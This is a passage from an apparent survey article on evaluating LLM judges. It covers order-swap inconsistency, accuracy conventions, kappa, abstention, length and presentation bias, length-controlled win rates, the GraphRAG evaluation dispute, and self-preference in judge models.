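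Yu and colleagues conclude that the models are accurate when they express a clear preference, and that they go wrong mainly when they can't tell a good passage from a bad one. But the models seemed confident even when they were inconsistent. On about 75% of the inconsistent pairs, the judge gave its chosen passage a probability above 95% in both orders, although it chose a different passage each time. The judges also contradicted themselves on nearly a third of the pairs that set a top-graded passage against an irrelevant one. Leaving out inconsistent verdicts therefore removed some easy pairs as well as close ones, so the accuracy figure missed serious failures.

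### Counting only verdicts that are right in both orders

Many tests of judges count inconsistent verdicts as wrong instead of discarding them. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) calls this measure "consistent accuracy" and counts the judge as correct only if it identifies the better answer in both orders. The name is easy to confuse with consistent-only accuracy, but for Qwen in the table above, consistent accuracy would be 50.6% and consistent-only accuracy would be 92.7%.

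In *AMULET*, Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues (2025) used the both-orders convention to test GPT-4o as a judge of long conversations. With the first prompt, the judge labels what each turn does, such as asking a question or giving thanks, before it picks the better reply. If the verdicts from the two orders disagree, the judge gets a second prompt and compares the replies on principles such as truth and relevance. If those verdicts disagree too, it gets a third prompt and gives only a choice and an explanation. The table shows the results on one set of human preferences, with the last two columns calculated from the first three.

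| Prompts used | Right in both orders | Inconsistent | Wrong in both orders | Consistent-only accuracy | Accuracy with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 59.8% | 15.9% | 24.3% | 71.1% | 67.8% |
| First and second | 62.6% | 9.1% | 28.3% | 68.9% | 67.2% |
| All three | 64.1% | 5.0% | 30.9% | 67.5% | 66.6% |

The extra prompts raised the both-orders accuracy by 4.3 points and lowered the consistent-only accuracy by 3.6. Both-orders accuracy can't fall when a later prompt settles an inconsistent pair, because that pair already counts as an error. Here the later prompts settled 10.9% of the pairs, getting 4.3% right and 6.6% wrong. A coin toss would have done better, which is why accuracy with half credit fell slightly. (When Ramnath and colleagues reran the first prompt, its both-orders accuracy was 58% instead of 59.8%, so a difference of a point or so means little.)

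On the other three sets of preferences, the judge got between 57% and 68% of the pairs newly settled by the extra prompts right, which is better than guessing. Consistent-only accuracy still fell on all three, because the judge was less accurate on these pairs than on the ones it had already settled. Of the three measures, only half credit rose when the newly settled verdicts were better than guesses and fell when they weren't.

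The both-orders convention also makes it hard to compare different kinds of judges. A reward model scores each reply separately, so the order of the replies can't change its verdict. Three reward models scored 63.3%, 66.3% and 68.7% on the preferences in the table. GPT-4o with the first prompt scored lower than all three, at 59.8%, but with half credit for inconsistent verdicts it would be second, at 67.8%.

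### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of how far two raters agree beyond chance. If p_o is the share of cases on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each uses each label, then

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e).

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated it for 21 judges, some released as recently as March 2026. On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with people ranged from 79% to 85%, but their kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap of 34 to 41 points for every judge to chance agreement.

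Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap between 85% raw agreement and the reported typical kappa of 0.48. With three equally common labels, p_e is one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The two measures appear to cover different votes, since raw agreement leaves out pairs that people called ties while kappa seems to keep them. With the same p_e, a kappa of 0.48 implies about 65% agreement over all three labels, close to the 66% that GPT-4 reached on all votes in 2023. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from leaving out ties. On RewardBench, where people always preferred one answer, the average gap was only about 10 points.

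Kappa does not undo the effect of discarding inconsistent verdicts either. In the search study, the right passage came first exactly half the time, so chance agreement (p_e) is 0.5. Qwen's kappa would be 0.47 over all its calls and 0.85 over the consistent ones.

The choice of convention hardly affects the measured accuracy of the most consistent recent judges. Norman and colleagues also swapped the order of the answers on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The verdict changed on about 2% of pairs with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and on 38% with GPT-4o-mini. If every change is a reversal, discarding those pairs multiplies the amount by which a judge's accuracy exceeds 50% by 1.02 for the first two judges and by 1.6 for GPT-4o-mini.

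### When the judge may abstain

Discarding inconsistent verdicts is reasonable when the aim is to decide individual pairs and a person or a stronger model can decide the pairs left without a verdict. The judge's accuracy on the other pairs is then useful, as long as the researcher also reports coverage, the share of pairs that get a verdict.

The search study shows why both figures matter. Qwen would leave 45.4% of the pairs to people and get 4.0% of all pairs wrong, while Llama would leave 32.0% and get 10.4% wrong. If people always decide correctly, Qwen is cheaper when a wrong verdict costs more than about 2.1 times as much as a human check. Otherwise Llama is cheaper, despite its lower accuracy on consistent verdicts.

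A judge can also abstain based on its probabilities. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) average the probability the judge gives an answer across both orders, and accept the verdict only if the average is far enough from 50%. If the judge gives A 97% in one order and B 97% in the other, each answer averages 50%, so the judge abstains on a contradiction that a single call would miss.

Badshah and colleagues used human labels to set the cutoff so that at most 10% of accepted verdicts would be wrong on average. On MT-Bench, Llama-3.1-70B was wrong on 24.5% of all pairs, but on only 9.8% of the 54% it accepted. Qwen2.5-7B reached a similar error rate by accepting only 25% of the pairs, and Qwen2.5-32B did so on RewardBench while accepting 98%. All three could be reported as about 90% accurate, even though Qwen2.5-7B left three quarters of the pairs without an accepted verdict. The test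 left out pairs that people had called ties, and the 10% guarantee holds only if new pairs come from the same mix as the labelled ones.

Low confidence is a better warning sign for some judges than for others. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested JEV, a commercial judge that returns probabilities instead of text. It gave inconsistent verdicts on 95 of 1,850 pairs, and only 3 of those involved a confidence of 90% or more, unlike the search judges' contradictions. On a wider set of 4,850 items, JEV was right 88.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 94.7% on the 3,744 items (77%) where it was at least 90% confident, and 67.7% on the other 1,106.

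Uncertain items can be judged again instead of discarded. On 1,610 new pairs, Li and colleagues sent GPT-6 the 31% on which JEV was least sure. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a related method that sends uncertain items to a second mode of evaluation. This method gave verdicts on more items than abstention alone while keeping the error rate within a set limit.

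Comparing judges at the same coverage avoids rewarding the one that abstains most. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) compares methods of spotting unreliable verdicts from panels of judges in this way. On Chatbot Arena, the panel's majority was wrong on 34.3% of all items. Among the half that each method rated safest, the error rate was 19.5% with the paper's own method and between 22% and 25% with the four alternatives.

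High accuracy on the accepted pairs does not justify calculating a win rate from those pairs alone. The judge in the earlier example, which has a fixed position bonus and no randomness, is right every time it gives a consistent verdict, yet its consistent-only win rate overstates the better model's lead. To avoid this error, the evaluator has to include the verdicts from the person or stronger model in the win rate.

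## Do verdicts that survive the order swap still reward length and presentation?

Verdicts that survive the order swap can still reward length and presentation, because the swap changes only the order of the answers. A judge that favours longer answers regardless of quality will pick the longer one in both orders, so its verdict counts as consistent. Dropping the inconsistent verdicts then makes the effect of length look bigger. Studies disagree about how strong length bias is in current judges, partly because they give the judges different questions.

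### Why the swap misses some biases

The judge with a fixed position bonus, b, might also add a bonus, c, to the longer answer. If A is longer and leads B by d in quality, A's margin is d + c + b in the favoured position and d + c − b in the other. The swap reverses the sign of b but does not change c. The judge picks A both times whenever d + c is greater than b, which can happen even if A is the worse answer (d is negative).

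The same is true of any other feature that stays with an answer when the order is swapped, such as headings, bullet points or the citation marks that judges favored in TraceJudgeBench. Averaging the two orders balances out position bias but leaves these other preferences in the win rate.

Dropping inconsistent verdicts increases the error caused by length bias. Suppose two models are equally good, but A writes longer answers and length alone gives it a half-credit win rate of 60%. If half the verdicts are inconsistent, 100 pairs give A 35 consistent wins, 15 consistent losses and 50 inconsistent verdicts. The consistent-only win rate is 35/50 = 70%, so the error grows from 10 points to 20. Dropping a fraction f of verdicts as inconsistent multiplies A's lead over 50% by 1/(1 − f), whatever caused the lead.

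McNemar's test correctly detects that the judge prefers A, but not that length is the reason. With these counts, z is 20/√50 = 2.83, and a judge with no preference between the models would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 200 tries.

Dropping inconsistent verdicts also changes which pairs remain. When two answers are equally good, the judge with fixed bonuses gives a consistent verdict only if c is greater than b. If the length bonus grows with the difference in length, equally good answers of similar length drop out, while those of very different length remain as wins for the longer answer.

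### A lead that disappeared

A dispute over document-search systems shows how much these biases can matter. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) looks up relevant text and gives it to a language model before the model answers. The simplest version, NaiveRAG, fetches passages that resemble the question. GraphRAG systems first turn the documents into a knowledge graph, a network of entities and their relations, and then search the graph.

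Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, re-examined the reported advantages of GraphRAG. Under the usual protocol, the GraphRAG system LightRAG beat NaiveRAG by 72% to 28%. The judge had to pick a winner from each pair of answers and always saw LightRAG's answer first. LightRAG's answers were also usually longer.

Zeng and colleagues then changed several things at once:

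- The judge scored both answers from 0 to 5 on each of four criteria, in both orders and twice per order. They averaged the scores and called a tie if the totals were equal.
- They had the system with the shorter answer write a new one to match the longer, allowing a difference of 10 words. This worked for 85% of pairs, and they discarded the rest.
- They ran the whole comparison 25 times and reported the spread of win rates.
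- They wrote 150 new questions from the knowledge graph, and replaced "diversity" with "relevance" as one of the criteria.

LightRAG's lead disappeared, and NaiveRAG came out slightly ahead. GPT-4o-mini wrote and judged all the answers, so any self-preference should have favoured neither system.

### What caused the change?

Zeng and colleagues did not remove the changes one at a time, so their results don't show how much of the lost lead each change caused. But they did test some of the biases separately, mostly by comparing LightRAG with itself, where a fair judge should find no difference.

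| Change | Separate evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both orders | LightRAG against itself, with the order swapped | Win rates could differ by over 30 points |
| Matched lengths | LightRAG against itself, after removing position bias | A 25-token difference gave a gap of over 50 points |
| Repeated runs | NaiveRAG against another GraphRAG system, five times | Two wins each and one tie |
| New questions | Ratings by 40 people | More answerable from the source text, 4.40 against 2.92 out of 5 |
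| New scoring and criteria | None | Unknown |

The length test matters most here. The answers averaged about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), so 25 extra tokens made an answer roughly an eighth longer. Zeng and colleagues had already balanced the order, and length still produced a gap of more than 50 points (wider than 75% to 25%), which an evaluator who only swapped the order would have missed.

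Adding up the results in the table would not explain the original lead. Two answers from the same system are very close in quality, so even a small bias can decide the verdict. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the longer LightRAG answers beat the shorter ones by 90% to 10% when the usual protocol put the longer ones first. One set of LightRAG answers also beat another under four other judges. LightRAG and NaiveRAG retrieve different text, so their answers may differ more in quality, and the same biases might decide fewer of their comparisons.

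The effect of allowing ties is easier to estimate. On a collection of agriculture textbooks, LightRAG's developers reported a 66.7% win rate over NaiveRAG, while Zeng and colleagues measured 39.1%. The two rates differ by almost 28 points, but the old protocol had no ties and the new one usually had more than 20%. If ties made up 20% here, NaiveRAG won 40.9%, and counting each tie as half a win raises LightRAG's rate to 49.1%. About 10 points of the difference would then come from how ties are counted, and about 18 from everything else.

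The new questions could account for some of those 18 points. One of the old questions, written for a Harry Potter novel, asked which quantitative methods could predict box office success. The new questions ask about details in the source, and NaiveRAG did much worse on questions covering a large part of the graph than on questions about single entities or relations. Changing the mix of questions can therefore change the winner even if the judge's bias stays the same.

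Matching lengths is not neutral either, because the system with the shorter answer gets another attempt and can use more of the text it retrieved. If the new answer is better as well as longer, part of NaiveRAG's gain is real. Discarding the 15% of pairs that would not match could also cause selection bias if those pairs favoured one system.

Under the new protocol, LightRAG tied with itself, as it should. This is a useful check on position, length and chance, but it can't detect a preference for one system's style because both answers come from the same system. A better test would judge the original LightRAG and NaiveRAG answers in both orders, then match their lengths, and then change the questions.

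Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, provide independent evidence that position affects verdicts. Their judge compared summaries written with ordinary RAG to summaries written with a GraphRAG system that searches small neighbourhoods of the graph. Swapping the order of the summaries changed the results substantially and sometimes reversed them.

Other preferences survived the swap. The judge consistently rated ordinary RAG as more comprehensive and a GraphRAG system that searches high-level summaries as more diverse. On QMSum, one of the test sets, the GraphRAG system scored about half as high as ordinary RAG on ROUGE-2, which counts two-word phrases shared with a human-written summary. The swap shows only that position did not decide the diversity verdict, which may still be right because a diverse summary can use different words from the human one.

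### Equalising the length of summaries

Zarei and colleagues asked four models to summarise each newspaper article in about a tenth of its length, but the models often missed the target. GPT-OSS-120b came within 10% of the target on 60% of first drafts, and GLM-4.5-Air on only 7%. When four judges compared these drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs. On average, the winning summary was 13 to 14 words longer than the losing one.

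The researchers then used Divide-Verify-Refine to enforce the limit. A program counts the words in a draft and reports the difference from the target, and the model tries again until the length is right. Only 4 of the 800 summaries were still outside the limit after 100 attempts.

With lengths equalised, the longer summary won about 57% of decided pairs, with individual judges ranging from 54.7% to 59.1%. Its advantage over 50% fell from 24 percentage points to 7, and winners were about one word longer on average. The number of rewrites had almost no correlation with the judges' preferences, so the rewriting probably did not cause the change.

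This is strong evidence that length, or something that came with it, drove many of the original verdicts. It doesn't prove that all 24 points were bias, because a longer summary can include a fact that a shorter one leaves out. The remaining 7 points may not be bias either, since the models that wrote slightly longer summaries may also have written better ones. Even with length controlled, the judges often flipped their verdicts on these summaries under forced choice.

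### How a length-controlled win rate works

When an evaluator can't rewrite the answers, a regression can estimate what the win rate would have been at equal length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) presents the best-known version of this method. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, on 805 instructions. It already randomised the order of the answers, but developers could still raise their scores by making their models write more.

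Dubois and colleagues model the log-odds that the judge prefers a model's answer as the sum of three terms:

log-odds of a win = model + φ × tanh(length difference / s) + instruction.

The first term is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the second, s is the standard deviation of the length difference and φ measures how strongly the judge responds to length. The tanh function levels off, so the first hundred extra words matter more than the next hundred. The third term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

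Suppose models A and B are equally good and the judge adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever answer is longer. The longer answer then wins 73% of the time. If A's answer is longer on 80% of prompts and shorter on the rest, A's raw win rate is 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 27%, or about 64%. Because A wins much less often when its answer is shorter, the regression attributes its lead to length and gives a length-adjusted win rate of 50%.

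To test the method, Dubois and colleagues told models to answer either as concisely or in as much detail as possible. The table shows how each model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's standard answers changed.

| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: detailed | Raw: rise in points | Controlled: concise | Controlled: detailed | Controlled: rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.4 | 41.9% | 51.6% | 9.7 |
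| GPT-4 (0613 version) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 13.8 | 21.6% | 33.8% | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 15.2 | 18.2% | 30.3% | 12.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 10.9 | 23.0% | 23.2% | 0.2 |

The correction almost removed the instruction's effect for Mixtral but not for Claude 2.1, whose win rate still rose by 12 points when it gave more detail. Either the regression missed part of the length bias or the detailed answers really were better. Across 38 models, length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's public votes from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for this improvement is modest (p = 0.07), and the voters may favour long answers too.

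The method needs the length difference between A's answers and the baseline's to vary. If A's answers are always longer by about the same amount, the regression can't separate the effect of quality from the effect of length. Dubois and colleagues add a small penalty on the length term, so the fit attributes results to the model first and to length second. This stops a developer from truncating a model's bad answers so that the losses count as an effect of length. It may also let a consistently long-winded model keep some of its unfair advantage.

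Researchers still use the method. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) turned 20 examples of people's preferences into a written prompt. They compared a model given this prompt with the same model without it and with a version trained on about 1,000 preferences. The judge made three passes over each pair, with the positions rotated. They then ran a simpler regression with the difference in character count as the only predictor.

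Length control raised 10 of the 21 win rates, lowered 7 and left 4 unchanged, but never changed the winner. Krishnan and colleagues say the shifts were within six points, although one rate rose nine points, from 61% to 70%. Most comparisons used only 100 prompts, so the margins of error were often larger than the shifts.

On a set of general requests, the judge seems to have slightly favoured shorter answers, the reverse of the usual bias. The model with the written prompt gave answers that were 466 characters shorter on average than those of the model without it, and controlling for length lowered the prompted model's win rate from 55% to 51%. Evaluators therefore shouldn't apply a standard penalty to every model that gives long answers.

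### Longer answers can be better

The main objection to length control is that a longer answer may be better because it tells the reader more. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits an answer's quality into "desirability", such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information in it. Hu, Song and colleagues argue that length affects the win rate mainly through information mass.

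GPT-4 Turbo judged altered versions of its own answers against the originals. Repeating an answer three times made it much longer but lowered its win rate below 50%. Padding an answer with broad, unrelated details also lowered its win rate below 50%. Asking for more comprehensive answers raised the win rate, and asking for concise ones lowered it. With a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic, GPT-4 Turbo reached a 70.2% win rate against its ordinary answers on AlpacaEval.

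These results rule out a judge that simply counts words, but they don't show that every extra detail helped the reader. Hu and colleagues measured information with conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is, and unpredictable text can still be irrelevant. In one of their examples, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, the judge chose the long answer and people chose the short one.

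Their alternative to regression, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. They used it to study direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and often makes it write more. Win rates rose after this training on both benchmarks, but more on AlpacaEval, where the reference length is fixed. Length seems to have exaggerated a real improvement.

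Whether to control for length depends on how the win rate will be used. A company choosing a model for short customer replies may want to know which is better at equal length. Someone who wants thorough research reports would lose useful information if the evaluator removed the benefit of extra detail. Reporting the win rate with and without length control shows how much of a lead depends on length, even if readers disagree about how much of it is deserved.

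### A study that found almost no length bias

Norman and colleagues report that length bias was tiny in all 21 judges they tested. On MT-Bench, they measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the highest value was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini. Zarei and colleagues used essentially the same statistic on their uncontrolled summaries and got about 0.25, with a clear effect for every judge. The correlation was still 0.16 after they equalised the lengths.

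Newer models can't explain this difference, because both studies used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b as judges. The tasks may explain part of it. The newspaper summaries differed little in quality, so length could more easily affect the verdict, while MT-Bench includes answers from models of very different ability.

A correlation near zero also doesn't prove that a judge ignores length. If weaker models in the sample tend to write longer answers, the judge's preference for long answers and its preference for good ones can cancel out. An unbiased judge can also show a positive correlation if the better models write more. The AlpacaEval regression reduces this problem by including separate terms for the model and the instruction.

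The correlations are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 comparisons, a true correlation of zero would typically be measured at about 0.02 above or below zero, yet all 21 results are closer to zero than that. This is less odd because the judges saw the same answers and so would have similar chance errors, but it is still worth checking. A test that includes both orders needs to reverse the length difference when it swaps the answers. Otherwise, consistent verdicts cancel out, and even a judge that always picks the longer answer would show a correlation of zero.

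Norman and colleagues used one prompt and switched off the reasoning models' reasoning, and they warn against concluding that length bias is solved. Their finding is a reason to measure length bias for each judge and task rather than assume it is large.

### Rankings can survive a bias that distorts win rates

*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) provides stronger evidence that presentation may matter less than critics fear. In the study, models wrote free-text responses to questions from five benchmarks with known answers, including school maths and graduate-level science. A judge without the answer key compared pairs of responses and picked the one it was more confident was correct. Remeli and Hardt used a Bradley-Terry model to rank the models from these verdicts, then compared that ranking with the ranking by actual accuracy.

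With the small open model GPT-OSS-20b as the judge, the two rankings agreed closely on four of the five benchmarks, with 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that the judge itself almost always answered incorrectly, 20% of pairs were in the wrong order.

Remeli and Hardt then added terms to the Bradley-Terry model for answer length, headers, bold text, lists and self-preference. The correction slightly improved the match with accuracy on some benchmarks but barely changed the rankings. This is surprising because in about 58% of comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so the verdict could not depend on which answer was correct.

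One reason is that presentation can indicate which model is more accurate. Some models keep repeating themselves after giving the final answer, which Remeli and Hardt call echo. Less accurate models did this more often, so a judge that penalises echo tends to favour the more accurate model even when both answers are correct.

An experiment confirmed that echo (repeated text) makes the judge less likely to choose an answer. Across 500 pairs, the o3 model chose answer A 65% of the time. Adding repeated text to A cut this to 29%, and adding it to B raised it to 81%. The penalty applied to whichever answer contained the repeated text, so swapping the order would not remove it. When only one answer was correct, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

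This fits with Hu and colleagues' finding that copying an answer three times makes it lose. Zeng and colleagues, by contrast, observed that adding meaningless tokens may improve an answer's chances. A judge might score obvious repetition lower but score a little undetected padding higher. The instructions probably matter too, since the GraphRAG tests included "comprehensiveness" as a criterion, while Remeli and Hardt asked only about correctness.

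A ranking is also less sensitive to bias than a win rate. A length bonus that raises a model's win rate against an equal model from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to its log-odds of winning. The same bonus can't put a weaker model ahead of one that would otherwise win more than 60% of their comparisons. It still changes the reported win rate, and it can decide the winner when two models are as close as LightRAG and NaiveRAG.

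Remeli and Hardt ranked sets of 10 to 27 models of widely varying ability, and they removed models whose accuracy was within one point of another model's. On the school maths benchmark, keeping those close models lowered the rank agreement slightly, from 0.85 to 0.82. They did not test open-ended tasks such as writing or advice, which have no answer key, and they acknowledge that bias may affect absolute scores more than rankings.

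They also did not test models trained specifically to win comparisons. After such training, well-presented answers might no longer be more likely to be accurate. Some evidence suggests this has happened with length. When Dubois and colleagues introduced length control, the models that fell furthest on AlpacaEval were open models trained on human preferences, whose developers could have optimized for the benchmark.

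## What does relying on a single judge model add?

A single judge can affect a win rate in two ways. It may favour answers from its own model family, by 3 to 8 percentage points in one well-controlled recent study. And if the evaluator drops inconsistent verdicts, the win rate includes only the prompts on which that judge was consistent. A panel of judges reduces the effect of one model's favouritism but not of the biases that the judges share, and requiring the whole panel to agree discards even more pairs.

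### Each judge keeps a different set of prompts

Suppose two judges compare models A and B on the same 50 maths prompts and 50 writing prompts.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths: W, L, I | 30, 15, 5 | 25, 5, 20 |
| Writing: W, L, I | 25, 20, 5 | 5, 5, 40 |
| Inconsistency share | 10% | 60% |
| Half-credit win rate | 60% | 60% |
| Consistent-only win rate | 61.1% | 75% |
| Maths prompts among those kept | 50% | 75% |

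If the evaluator counts each inconsistent verdict as half a win, A's win rate is 60% with either judge. If the evaluator drops those verdicts, A's win rate is 61% with one judge and 75% with the other, and the 75% is based mostly on maths comparisons.

In *Who Judges Matters*, judges from four open model families compared the same 1,164 pairs of answers in both orders. Qwen reversed its verdict on 42.1% of the pairs and Gemma on 78.8%, so dropping the reversals would leave about 674 pairs for Qwen and 247 for Gemma. If a win rate was 55% with each reversal counted as half a win, dropping the reversals would raise it to 58.6% with Qwen as the judge and 73.6% with Gemma.

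Two judges can also name winners on different pairs, even if they almost always agree when both name one. Zheng and colleagues compared the verdicts of GPT-4 and Claude on 3,062 pairs from Chatbot Arena, counting each judge's inconsistent verdicts as ties. Both judges named a winner on 1,712 pairs, and they named the same one on 95% of those. Across all pairs, however, they agreed on only 66%. In about nine tenths of their disagreements, one judge named a winner and the other's verdict counted as a tie.

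### Self-preference needs a baseline

A judge that picks its own answers 70% of the time may be biased, or it may write better answers. To tell these apart, researchers need another measure of quality, such as human votes, an answer key or verdicts from other models. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define the bias as

bias = share of pairs on which the judge picks its own answer − share on which its own answer is better.

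Suppose the judge's answer is better on 60 of 100 pairs. The judge picks its own answer on 54 of those 60 and on 16 of the other 40, or 70 times in all. Its bias is 10 points, which is the 16 undeserved wins minus the 6 deserved wins it missed.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates from LLM judges with those from human votes. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own answers a 25% higher win rate. The researchers did not conclude that either judge was biased towards itself, because they had little data, both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

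Those win rates also leave out ties, so each one covers only the pairs that its judge, Claude or human, could decide. Claude contradicted itself more often than GPT-4 on near-identical answers, so dropping contradictions may have increased Claude's apparent preference more than GPT-4's.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) suggested a possible cause in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. Using news summaries, they found that self-preference correlated with self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from other text. Roytburg and colleagues reran this experiment and three later ones, and concluded that most of the measured effect had a more ordinary explanation.

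### Bad marking can look like favouritism

A judge can give itself an undeserved win only on questions where it wrote the worse answer. These tend to be questions that are hard for the judge, so it may be bad at marking any answers to them. If it guesses on such questions, it will pick its own wrong answer half the time, even with no bias towards its own answers.

Roytburg and colleagues tested whether judges pick their own losing answers because of self-preference or poor marking. They took questions where the judge's answer had lost to a reference answer and replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost. If the judge picks the replacement as often as it picked its own answer, the cause is poor marking, not self-preference.

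The table shows some of their results on AlpacaEval, where other models supplied the quality labels. The last column is the judge's extra preference for its own worse answer over another model's worse answer.

| Judge | Picks its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
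| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

The smallest Qwen model picks its own answer about half the time when that answer is worse, but it picks other models' worse answers about as often. Qwen2.5-32B makes fewer such mistakes, and more than half of them seem to be specific to its own answers. Across 16 models and 9 datasets, poor judging explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

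This is a strong objection to the older figures, but the method could hide some real bias. If the replacement comes from the judge's own model family, any preference the judge has for the whole family cancels out. Two answers may also lose to the reference by different margins.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a judge gives its own answer with a "gold" judgment of the same answer. This accounts for the quality of the judge's own answer, but it doesn't show whether the judge would overrate another model's weak answer as much.

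### Keep the answer, change the judge

*Who Judges Matters* compares how different judges treat the same answers, so it doesn't need a perfect measure of quality. The judges come from four families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. No judge saw its own answers, so the study measures preference for a judge's own family rather than for its own answers. Each win rate in the table is averaged over the two answer orders. The last column shows the result of the more obvious calculation, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others.

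| Family | Win rate from its own family's judge | Win rate from the other three judges | Difference | Obvious calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |

The Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families equally, but the obvious calculation makes Qwen look very biased and Yi perfectly fair because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The average difference over the four families is 6.7 points, which is larger than most gaps between neighbours in the top ten of an AlpacaEval leaderboard, where the median gap was about 1.1 points.

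Adding blind human labels did not shrink the effect on the 248 pairs where the researchers could make the comparison. But the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the pairs they read, so the labels were noisy and small differences in quality could still contribute to the effect.

Familiarity may partly explain why judges prefer answers from their own model family. On average, the judges gave each token in those answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers. Controlling for this in a regression cut the family effect by 61%. Text that is easy to predict may also be better, so this does not prove that familiarity causes the preference.

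This effect triples to 21.1 points on consistent pairs, which is more than the usual multiplier explains. The judges reversed 55.4% of their verdicts overall. If every judge had reversed verdicts at that rate for every family, the effect would have risen to only about 15 points. The rest of the increase comes from differences in reversal rates across judges and families.

### Does hiding the author help?

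Two studies from late 2026 seem to contradict each other about self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections instead of written text, which removed differences in writing style. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, they showed no self-preference, but a small effect in the opposite direction. Among selections of equal quality, judges raised the scores of those labelled "self" and lowered the scores of those labelled "other", whether or not the labels were true.

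*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Seven of eight judges still did so without the scoring rubric. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, rather than increasing it as one would expect.

The results are compatible if judges respond to the text itself. Even with the name hidden, a medical answer still reflects the model's style and what it has learned about medicine, while a selection reveals much less. A model that has learned a false medical claim will repeat it in its answer and then mark that answer as correct. Outside judges would see this as self-preference, although the model may not have recognised the answer as its own. Hiding names takes little effort, but it may not remove the bias from written answers.

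### LaoBench: each judge puts itself first

*LaoBench* (Gao, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models on 500 open-ended prompts in Lao. Two judges, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-Max, compared each model's answers with GPT-5's. The win rates average both answer orders and count ties as half a win, so discarded pairs cannot explain any difference between the two judges' win rates.

| Model | Win rate, Gemini as judge | Win rate, Qwen as judge | Difference |
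|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 54.2% | 48.9% | +5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.0% | 47.6% | +3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.5% | 50.1% | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-Plus (with reasoning) | 47.7% | 45.2% | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025 version) | 45.5% | 51.8% | −6.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 45.2% | 52.8% | −7.6 |

Each judge ranked itself first, and the Gemini judge ranked Qwen3-Max eleventh out of twelve. Gemini led Qwen3-Max by 9 points under the Gemini judge and trailed it by 4 under the other, so with only one judge, the choice of judge would have decided which of the two models appeared clearly better.

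Both models' win rates cross 50% when the judge changes. Inconsistent verdicts alone are unlikely to have caused this shift, because counting each one as half a win pulls a win rate towards 50% but not past it.

The differences between the judges don't always follow model family, since the Qwen judge was harsher than the Gemini judge on Qwen3-Plus with reasoning. With only two judges, the table can't show which is closer to the truth. Gao and colleagues had Lao speakers check 50 prompts. The speakers' preferences matched the LLM judges' 84% of the time, but the published figure doesn't separate the two judges.

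### CodeHOI: the same order, different gaps

In *CodeHOI*, Park, Chang and Park (2026) had four recent models write programs that simulate hands handling objects. The same four models then judged the resulting animations, comparing 120 pairs in both orders. An inconsistent verdict counted as half a win for each side. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, with an average of 1,000 in this study.

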